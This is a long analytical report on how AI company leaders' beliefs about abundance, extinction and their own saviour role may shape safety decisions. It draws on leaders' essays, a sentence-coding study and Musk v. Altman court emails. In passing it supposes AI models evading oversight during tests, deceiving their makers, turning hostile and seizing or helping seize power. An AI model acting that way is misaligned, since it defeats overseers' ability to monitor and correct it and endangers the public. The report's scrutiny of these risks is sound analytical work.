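# AI Company Leaders' Utopian, Apocalyptic and Messianic Beliefs, and Their Effect on Safety Decisions

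## What the question is and what would count as an answer

The people who run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies make claims about their own product that would sound strange in most other industries. Some say AI could end disease and scarcity, some say it could kill everyone, and many say both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind continue to build AI even though executives at all three have said publicly that it could lead to human extinction, as the essay *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech…* points out.

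The risks these leaders name are large. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Bridge engineers aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. That comparison comes from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers calculate their figure while AI researchers mostly go by intuition, making a guess that insiders call "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

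The puzzle reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team studying how to make AI pursue its makers' intended goals, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people then asked why anyone who believed this would keep working on AI.

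Coxon's targets were the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Most of them are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, though definitions vary. Their leaders make safety decisions, meaning they choose whether to start training a larger model, how long to test it, whether to release it and to whom, and when to delay or stop. They also write the rules for these choices, including who can overrule them. If a leader's beliefs about paradise or ruin influence those decisions, the beliefs matter to other people too.

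### Four beliefs

Religious studies calls this kind of belief an eschatology, which TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) explains as a person's set of beliefs about where things are headed and what that implies for the present. Critics often treat the AI industry's eschatology as a single belief system. *Whose Safety?* (2026) follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who group seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. On this account, the promise of utopia carries a risk of apocalypse, because a technology powerful enough to remake human existence could also end it.

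Utopian and apocalyptic forecasts both start from the premise that AI will be enormously powerful. But people who share that premise draw different conclusions from it, so this report should distinguish at least four beliefs.

One belief is that AI will bring abundance. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, mostly hold this belief without fearing catastrophe. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes them as expecting a glorious utopia and thinking the existential risk is low. TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* quotes a man who hopes for something bigger than the industrial revolution and is "not at all worried about AGI".

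The belief that AI may bring catastrophe also occurs on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the present race to bring death, not abundance, although they add that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy. Many people hold both beliefs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety policy, which promises "enormous societal value" and in the next sentence warns of catastrophic risks to public security.

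A stranger belief is that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the writer David A. Price calls people who hold this belief "cheerful apocalyptics". The best-known of them is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the learning methods behind much of modern AI. This belief is a value judgement, whereas the other two are forecasts. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely and someone who does not much mind it may both approve a dangerous model, but better evidence about the risk could change only the first person's mind.

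The last belief, the messianic one, is that the leader himself or his company has a special part in securing the good outcome or averting the bad one. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes tech "prophets" who claim that only they can keep humanity safe from their own creations. A person can expect catastrophe without believing this. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. A founder could also expect neither utopia nor catastrophe, only a large and important industry, and still be sure that it will go wrong unless he runs it.

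Sorting beliefs works better than sorting people into camps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) divides expert opinion into three schools, though it notes that not every expert fits cleanly into one. A leader may hold two of the four beliefs firmly, a third only sometimes and the fourth not at all, and each belief would affect a safety decision differently.

### Three routes to a distorted decision

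A belief can change a decision without distorting it, as when a leader correctly sees a danger and delays a release because of it. A belief distorts a decision when it goes beyond the evidence. It can do this by skewing the leader's view of the stakes, estimate of the risk, or opinion of himself.

An example with invented numbers shows how beliefs about the stakes can change a safety decision. A safety team asks for three more months of testing, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise kill 100 million people. On average, the testing saves 100,000 lives. The leader believes that his AI, once released, will save a million lives a month. He therefore expects a three-month delay to lose three million lives, and he refuses. If the true benefit is 10,000 lives a month, the delay would lose only 30,000, and he should have agreed. He judged the risk correctly but overestimated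 the benefit of release. Inflated stakes can also make a leader more careful than the evidence warrants. If he imagines that the flaw would kill all eight billion people, he expects the testing to save eight million lives on average, and he approves it even though he still believes the delay would lose three million.

A biased estimate of the risk works differently. Suppose testers report that a new model tried to evade oversight in 3 runs out of 100. A leader who wants to release it asks whether the test scenario was realistic, finds it somewhat artificial, and sets the result aside. He would not have asked if the count had been zero. Each of his questions is reasonable, but he questions only the bad results, so his estimate is biased towards release. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect a similar bias in the published risk figures. They compare the people who give such figures to a first-time bridge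 contractor who admits to a 20% chance of obstacles because he cannot deny that there is some risk and does not want to worry anyone. This is a guess about motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the true risk is far higher. They also make the more careful point that a subjective estimate can err in either direction.

The leader may also overestimate his own competence or virtue. Suppose he puts the chance of disaster at 10% if his company reaches AGI first and at 30% if a rival does. Racing then seems cautious, reasoning that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls benevolent preemption. His 10% may be sound, but the 20-point gap is doubtful because it depends on his opinion of himself and his competitors. If the leaders of five labs each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*,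 summarises the journalist Kevin Roose's portrait of Amodei as a man who thinks he is building the bomb and must get there before the reckless do. VandeHei adds that it is unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. This is one journalist's summary of another's interpretation of Amodei's motives, so it is more useful as an illustration of this reasoning than as proof that any leader has followed it.

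### Motivated reasoning and what resembles it

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it supports the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The standard account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It separates accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion they want, sometimes combine them into new theories, and accept the conclusion only if the result would persuade a dispassionate observer. Because they don't see that their goal influenced the search, they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

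On her account, people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. This limits bias a lot in bridge-building, which has a long record of measured failures. No such record exists for superintelligence, so a clever executive can make a respectable case for a 1% risk or a 50% one, and having to justify his belief does little to limit his bias.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that psychologists now mostly use the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal is strong enough to outweigh the wish to be accurate. They also argue that the more central a view is to a person's identity, the more likely a challenge to it is to set off motivated reasoning, though they want more research on whether identity is always involved. On this view, a bad safety report would challenge the identity of a leader who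 sees himself as humanity's guardian, making motivated reasoning more likely. But Kunda's definition covers any wish about the outcome, including the wish for money, so a leader's judgement could be badly biased even if his utopian or messianic beliefs contributed nothing.

Honest error can look the same as motivated reasoning from outside. In the 1970s, critics of the early research showed that one could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without motives: people drew self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. A founder whose last five attempts at larger models succeeded may expect the sixth to succeed too, and he could be wrong without any wishful thinking. Hutmacher and colleagues still list how to tell the two apart as an open question in the field. The two need different remedies, because better information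 should correct an honest mistake but may not correct a motivated one.

Strategic speech is what leaders say for its effect on investors, recruits, regulators or the public, whether or not they believe it. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, records that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but left that threat out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023. He may have tailored his words to the audience on either occasion, or changed his mind in between. In 2026, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, some observers suspected the opposite tactic and took Hubinger's warning for "fear marketing". The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, replies that many AI researchers have believed and written such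 things since the mid-2000s, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That is good evidence that the researchers' fear is sincere, but weaker evidence about any particular chief executive.

A statement can also fall somewhere between a lie and a conviction. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives accept the argument for extinction in the abstract without really expecting it to happen, so that what they say, what they tell themselves and what they expect all differ. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes an industry that cultivated a myth of its own genius and now seems to believe it. If either is right, the question of whether a leader is "sincere" has no yes-or-no answer.

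Finally, a decision can suit the leader and still be sound. Suppose a model passes demanding tests, outside reviewers agree that it is safe, and the company earns a billion dollars by releasing it. The profit is a reason to check whether someone with the same test results and no shares in the company would also have released the model, but it is not evidence of bias.

### The test

A leader's belief made a difference to a decision if the same company, with the same money and rivals but a leader without the belief, would have decided otherwise. We can then ask whether the difference was for the worse. If the company would have made the same decision anyway, the belief doesn't explain it, however sincere or extravagant the belief may be.

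Political scientists have long asked this about statesmen, as in Jervis's *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013). For example, *How much does Trump matter?*, in The Strategist, says that if Al Gore had become president after the 2000 election, the United States would probably have gone to war in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon 1991) observed that scholars routinely judge a cause by imagining the case without it, as this example does, but that the method's status and viability were unclear.

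The political scientist Stephen Benedict Dyson points out that individual leaders matter when several options are reasonable, but are interchangeable when a choice is routine or a danger is so obvious that everyone would respond the same way. Many safety decisions seem to be of the first kind. Almost any chief executive would shut down a model that was attacking a hospital, but two sensible people could disagree about whether a puzzling test result justifies another month's delay.

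In the AI case, a leader's belief may have brought in the money that the test holds constant. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 talk of the end of the world helped executives raise tens of millions of dollars from funders who took it seriously. A company with the same money and a founder who lacked the belief might never have existed. The test should therefore hold the company fixed as it was just before the decision and change only the person deciding.

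The other complication is that the job may produce the belief, or at least the talk. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared essays that Altman and Amodei published within weeks of each other in 2024. Both men disavow the role of prophet while exercising its authority, and each essay presents its writer's company as indispensable to the future it describes. Because the two are competitors with good reason to sound different, Barkett concludes that the shared pattern reflects the position at least as much as the personality. If so, a replacement would soon write much the same essay. Two essays are limited evidence for that conclusion, and Barkett allows that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. The comparison also covers only what the two men wrote, and a successor who wrote the same essay might still decide differently about a release.

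We can't observe how the same company would have acted under different leaders, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind has gaps. Leaders' public writing may be strategic. Private messages that surface in lawsuits are more candid, but the litigants chose which ones to present. Former employees saw some of the decisions being made but had to infer the motives, and some left angry. A formal model can show how a belief would affect a decision, but not whether anyone holds that belief. Experimenters can assign motives at random, which comes closest to the missing comparison, but their subjects seldom make decisions that determine a company's future. Studies of chief executives cover many cases, mostly in industries where nobody has apocalyptic expectations. The labs' own decisions are what we are trying to explain, and commercial motives explain most of them just as well as grand ones do.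 The most informative decisions are those where a leader's beliefs favored one choice and financial interests favored another, although a company can also gain a reputation for care from a costly delay.

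## What leaders have said in public

AI company leaders often write at length about the future, including on their own websites. Because they choose the wording, these texts reliably show what the leaders want people to think they believe, but it is harder to tell whether they actually believe it.

### Altman

Altman stated the catastrophe belief clearly in February 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen, but he ranked AI above them because a virus would probably leave some people alive. He had planned to write only about what to do, and added the reasons to fear AI after showing drafts to a few people.

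In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would probably bring the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He may have been half joking. He also said that if he were president, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

When Altman and Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015, they presented distributing AI widely as the safeguard. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman as wanting AI to be free to everyone rather than held by "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". This is a mild form of the messianic belief, because the founders took it upon themselves to prevent a monopoly. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, a republished blog essay from the same month, quotes Musk making the same case and compares the plan to sending every household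 instructions for building a nuclear bomb.

Altman's later essays are mostly about abundance. In *The Intelligence Age* (23 September 2024), he wrote that everyone's life could be better than anyone's is now. He conceded that not everything would be positive, but thought the upside "so tremendous" that people owed it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had begun and that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. He still listed making AI reliably pursue human goals as a problem to solve, but he said almost nothing about extinction, the subject of his 2015 post.

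### Amodei

Amodei expects as much from AI as Altman does, and explains his reasoning in more detail. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argues that most progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing, and that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this as a sign that skill is the bottleneck, so millions of artificial researchers should speed things up. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments still take time. He expects the faster progress to defeat most cancers and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls all of it guesswork, but says he means it "earnestly and sincerely".

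In the same essay, Amodei warns against messianic belief. He is put off by AI company leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see companies as unilaterally shaping the world, or to see technological goals in religious terms.

Amodei's companion essay on risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he gave journalists an advance copy of the 38-page essay. In it, he asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared around 2027. They might turn hostile, work for terrorists, help a dictator or a company seize power, or put everyone else out of work. He rejects the argument that training inevitably makes AI seek power, but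 he finds AI systems unpredictable enough that disaster is a real possibility. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, which is compatible with the 25% chance of things going very badly that he has given elsewhere.

Amodei holds both the abundance belief and the catastrophe belief. It is less clear whether he holds the messianic one. He says that AI companies need careful watching and that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for this. But he wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead in powerful AI, so that no authoritarian country is first to use AI to build better AI. This is benevolent preemption on behalf of a group of countries, although his company would help supply the AI.

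### Musk, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Sutskever

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not. The statement gives no probability and commits its signatories to no specific action, but by signing it they publicly endorsed the view that AI could cause human extinction.

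Hassabis also holds the abundance belief. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Zuckerberg mostly holds only the abundance belief. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) he promised everyone a superintelligence of their own, mentioned safety only briefly, and contrasted Meta with rivals who he said wanted to direct the technology centrally.

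Sutskever is close to the messianic belief. He and a co-author wrote in a July 2023 OpenAI post that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. A year later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was superintelligence. Its founders said their business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure, which implies that safety work at other companies lacked that protection.

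Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause the training of their largest models, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. When xAI launched a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it were not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. This is the closest any of these leaders comes to believing that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, though he sounds more resigned than approving.

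### Counting the sentences

People who pick quotations like these can find roughly what they are looking for. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to avoid this by setting rules for whom to study and what to read. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology to solve complex social problems. It overlaps with the abundance belief, but a person could hold that belief without the doctrine, for example by expecting AI to cure cancer and still wanting legislators to decide who gets the drugs.

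He selected 19 people, starting with the chief executives and technology chiefs of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He added the managing partners of any of the ten largest venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, the top two executives of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Zuckerberg and Musk, whom he included for their influence.

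In March 2025 he searched for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that these people had published since 2017, and found 32. He scored each author's engagement with the subject by averaging two measures, the logarithm of their total word count and the number of separate publication dates, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. He then took two texts from each of the seven authors who scored above 0.5: Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

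Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. His example is "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", which gets one label for presenting technology as the driver of progress and another for promising a utopian future. Twelve labels cover such expressions of the doctrine, with mirror-image labels for sentences that contradict it. Another ten cover responses to worries about AI, such as dismissing a worry or proposing a remedy. He turned the counts into rates per 1,000 words, gave each label a weight of 1 or 2, and added up the totals for the doctrine (PRO) and against it (ANTI). They produce two scores:

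Adherence = PRO − ANTI

Balance = min(PRO, ANTI) / (PRO + ANTI)

Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences with a label of weight 2 and four with a label of weight 1. Those are rates of 3 and 2 per 1,000 words, so the sentences add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points to PRO. If responses to worries add 2 more, PRO is 10. If ANTI is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is one third. Balance ranges from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

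The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Andreessen's two texts and Altman's *The Intelligence Age* came out as strongly in favour and one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy came out as strongly against. Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian promise with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, then managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. The other, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged none.

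Pérez-Urbina calls this way of acknowledging risk "particularly insidious", because readers come to see more technology as the natural remedy for technology's harms. That may be true of some texts, but his weights make it hard to tell which. Acknowledging a risk counts 1 point against the doctrine, and proposing a technical remedy counts 2 points for it. A leader who writes one sentence admitting that a model might deceive its makers, and another proposing better tools to detect deception, is therefore scored as a supporter, even though such tools might be the right response to the danger. Since all 13 texts follow the pattern, including the one most opposed to the doctrine, we can't use it to distinguish a leader who takes a risk seriously from one who mentions it for show.

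The study provides even less evidence about which leaders believe what they write. Pérez-Urbina states that the scores are not objective measures of anyone's beliefs, and that differences between two texts by one author may reflect the audience. Altman's adherence score rose sharply between July and September 2024, probably too quickly for a change of worldview to explain it. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that qualified for inclusion. The study also did not examine whether leaders see themselves as saviours, which matters most for the messianic belief.

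One of its inferences also looks wrong. Pérez-Urbina takes the fact that 18 of his 19 people did not sign the March 2023 letter asking for a pause as a sign that they diverged from the safety concerns of the time. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement two months later, so they seem to have objected to pausing rather than to the claim that AI is dangerous.

### One essay or two?

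Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree about Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays. Pérez-Urbina scores Altman's essay among the most one-sided of the 14, but he classes Amodei's as "Benign Techno-Optimism" because Amodei questions whether progress is inevitable and proposes remedies other than technology. Barkett finds the same structure in both essays, with each man presenting AI as the next step in a history already under way and conceding some risks without changing his forecast.

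Part of the disagreement comes from method, since two essays can share an outline and still give very different amounts of space to doubt. But Barkett also thinks that Amodei's caveats don't really limit his predictions, and on this point Pérez-Urbina is more persuasive. Amodei rejects a century of progress in a year because he argues that experiments are slow, so at least one caveat does limit a prediction.

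Barkett's claim that each essay makes its author's company seem indispensable is harder to test. Amodei's essay seldom mentions Anthropic, but Barkett treats this restraint as part of the technique, since an essay describing a future that people cannot reach without such firms doesn't need to name them. Yet frequent praise of Anthropic would also have counted as evidence for the claim. A better test would be whether a leader says the good future could arrive without his company. Amodei comes close to saying so, since he thinks market forces make the development of AI and many of its benefits look inevitable.

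### Religion, ideology or marketing

Many critics describe belief in AGI as a secular religion. Like many religions, it involves a coming transformation, a paradise or a judgement, an end to death, and a few people who understand what is about to happen. Amodei complains of people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". The comparison is a useful warning that a community can protect its beliefs from contrary evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are false. The test is whether believers say what would change their minds. Amodei does this in part. He says that AI may not advance as fast as he imagines, and that he would support much stronger government action given stronger evidence of imminent danger.

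In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that seven movements share members, funders and ideals, inherit assumptions from twentieth-century eugenics, and explain why companies are trying to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do.

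The engineering objection does not depend on what leaders believe. The historical thesis explains where the industry's vocabulary and some of its early money came from, but it explains particular decisions much less well. Within the bundle, some longtermists would stop AGI to prevent extinction, while others would hurry towards it for the sake of future generations. Pérez-Urbina likewise thinks longtermism can either motivate criticism of the technology or make AGI look necessary. If an ideology is compatible with both stopping and racing, knowing that a leader holds it tells us little about what he will do.

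According to the marketing explanation, leaders talk about paradise and extinction because both make the product sound powerful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a theoretical version of this explanation. It argues that ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise and investment continues. In this theory, talk of existential risk also helps sustain investment, because it lets investors present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty.

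This fits some of the texts well. Amodei predicts a lifespan of 150 years 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, and nobody can refute that before then. But he also defines powerful AI in terms that people can check, such as proving unsolved theorems and working alone for weeks, and he guessed that it might arrive as early as 2026. Giving a date suggests that he wasn't trying to make his promise safe from refutation.

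Some leaders were afraid of AI before they had anything to sell, which is the best reply to the marketing explanation. Altman published his first post ten months before OpenAI was founded. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that Musk had given $10 million for research on AI risk by August 2015, when the two best-known institutes in the field each had a budget of about $1 million a year. That was a very large sum for the field, though small for a billionaire, and it is hard to see what it could have advertised.

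The reply has limits, because Altman had some financial interest in the subject in 2015. He was a professional investor in technology companies, and in June he said that he had recently put money into one doing AI safety research. His early fear also doesn't show that he is still afraid ten years later, or that he expresses the fear for the same reasons. But it does rule out the simplest version of the marketing story, in which OpenAI's founders invented the danger to promote its products.

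### How much a statement proves

A public statement is good evidence of belief only if someone who did not believe it would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start out 50% confident that a leader fears extinction, and that a leader who does would say so in public 90% of the time. If expressing fear helps to sell the product, an insincere leader might say the same thing 60% of the time, so hearing it should raise our confidence only to 60%. If the leader has nothing to gain, an insincere one might say it only 10% of the time, and hearing it should raise our confidence to 90%. A blog post from 2015 can therefore be better evidence than a longer essay from 2026 if the leader had less to gain in 2015.

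Statements against a leader's interest should also count for more, although it is often hard to say what that interest is. Amodei's view that AI companies need close scrutiny would be a damaging admission for most chief executives, but it is less so at a company whose reputation rests on being careful. Consistency is similarly hard to interpret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged Amodei's 2026 essay "entirely consistent" with his earlier statements and work. This counts against the idea that Amodei says whatever suits the moment, but it does not rule out a strategy that he has kept to for years.

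A leader can have a strategic reason for saying something and still believe it. Amodei openly gives several such reasons for usually discussing AI's risks instead of its benefits, including that he can do more to change the risks and that a company praising its own technology sounds like a propagandist. He says his earlier warnings led people to take him for a pessimist. Leaving a belief out of a speech is therefore poor evidence that a leader does not hold it. This also applies to Altman, who has recently said almost nothing about extinction.

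Whether or not these texts are sincere, they are useful because they put leaders' reasons on record, so outsiders can compare them with private messages, sworn testimony and later decisions. Amodei, for example, wrote in 2024 that market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway. If he is right, a three-month delay at Anthropic alone should lead to fewer deaths than the number of lives its own models might save in that time, because competitors would supply some of what it held back. If he ever defended a hurried release on the grounds that it would save patients, he would have to explain why a rival's model could not have saved them.

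## What court records and private papers show

Most of the private messages that we can compare with these leaders' public writing come from one lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, tried in Oakland, California, from 27 April to 18 May 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning it from a charity into a business that made them rich. He sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping.

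Musk lost because he sued too late. The nine jurors took about two hours to decide this, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The court therefore made no finding about whether anyone broke a promise, or why. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that the lead lawyers on both sides accepted this, and that Musk's lawyer saw strong grounds for an appeal.

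The judge also kept most discussion of catastrophe out of the trial. She told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, AP reported, and she barred Musk's expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from mentioning extinction. As a result, the trial produced far more evidence about who wanted control and money than about what anyone expected AI to do.

Emails from the time are generally better evidence than testimony, because witnesses in 2026 knew which answers would help their side. But the emails are incomplete. Each side chose what to release, some passages are blacked out, and the founders kept some subjects out of writing. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email.

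### How OpenAI began

Altman proposed the project to Musk on 25 May 2015, in the first message of the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. He was privately making the case for benevolent preemption more than six months before OpenAI's launch, and the email is consistent with a blog post he had written three months before it.

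Even if someone is bound to build AI, the argument doesn't show that Altman's group would build it more safely than Google. In June Altman added that the lab would use AI to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest future. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. The plan would have spread AI's benefits widely but left the hardest choices to five wealthy men from the technology industry.

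The emails also show that the founders' public enthusiasm for openness was partly strategic. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk the essay that compared sharing AI openly to mailing out instructions for a nuclear bomb. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough computers could otherwise copy the work and build an unsafe system. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

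They were open about part of this view. In an answer he drafted for a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016, Brockman said that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology, but he did not mention recruitment.

### Page and the "speciesist" remark

Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist". According to the Indian Express, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be fine so long as AI survived. If Musk's account is accurate, the head of Google held the rarest of the four beliefs, that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

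Musk was recalling a conversation from more than a decade earlier, and it helped his case to show that he had founded OpenAI for the public good. Gold, Delouya and Maruf asked Google for comment but reported none in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*. OpenAI had little reason to dispute the story, because it embarrasses a competitor.

An argument like this probably took place. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which relies on The New York Times, says it happened in front of other guests at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Evidence of Page's general view also comes from someone other than Musk. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay about people in AI who are untroubled by AIs pushing humanity aside. The essay recalls a conversation, recorded in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which Page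 argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. But someone could welcome digital minds and still expect humans to live alongside them, and the claim that Page didn't mind human extinction rests mostly on Musk's account.

The argument is less likely to have led to OpenAI. Musk agreed to Altman's plan four days before he turned 44 on 28 June 2015. If the argument happened at his birthday party that year, it may have strengthened his resolve, but it probably didn't give him the idea. Walter Isaacson's biography instead places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. In that case it could have been a cause, although Musk took two years to act on it, and the proposal still came from Altman.

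An email Musk sent to Brockman in February 2016 is better evidence of his fear, because he had no lawsuit to win at the time. He wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". However, he was also arguing that OpenAI should pay more to attract top researchers, and a businessman worried only about losing to a competitor would have wanted the same. He also seems to have feared what DeepMind's leaders would do with AI more than the AI itself.

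### The 2017 talks

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost up to $10 billion. The founders, including Musk, began negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published notes of a September call in which Musk asked how to turn the non-profit into a B-corp, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, or something similar. OpenAI is a party to the case and chose the extract, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers had already noted evidence that Musk himself considered such a change, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The founders disagreed over who would own and run the company.

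Musk set out his terms on 13 September. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors and the other founders three. The board would then grow to 12, or to about 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 directors, his share of the votes would fall from 57% to 25%, the lowest he would be comfortable with. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that he defended the plan in 2026 by saying that new shareholders would have diluted his control, as they had at Tesla.

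Musk's email supports him on that point, so he didn't invent the defence for the trial. But he also proposed that all but one of the existing directors must approve any new one. Any two directors could then have blocked a newcomer, so Musk's four could have kept the board at seven indefinitely. Musk thought such votes would rarely matter, because good boards are reasonable.

A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". By their account, he had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator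 if he chose.

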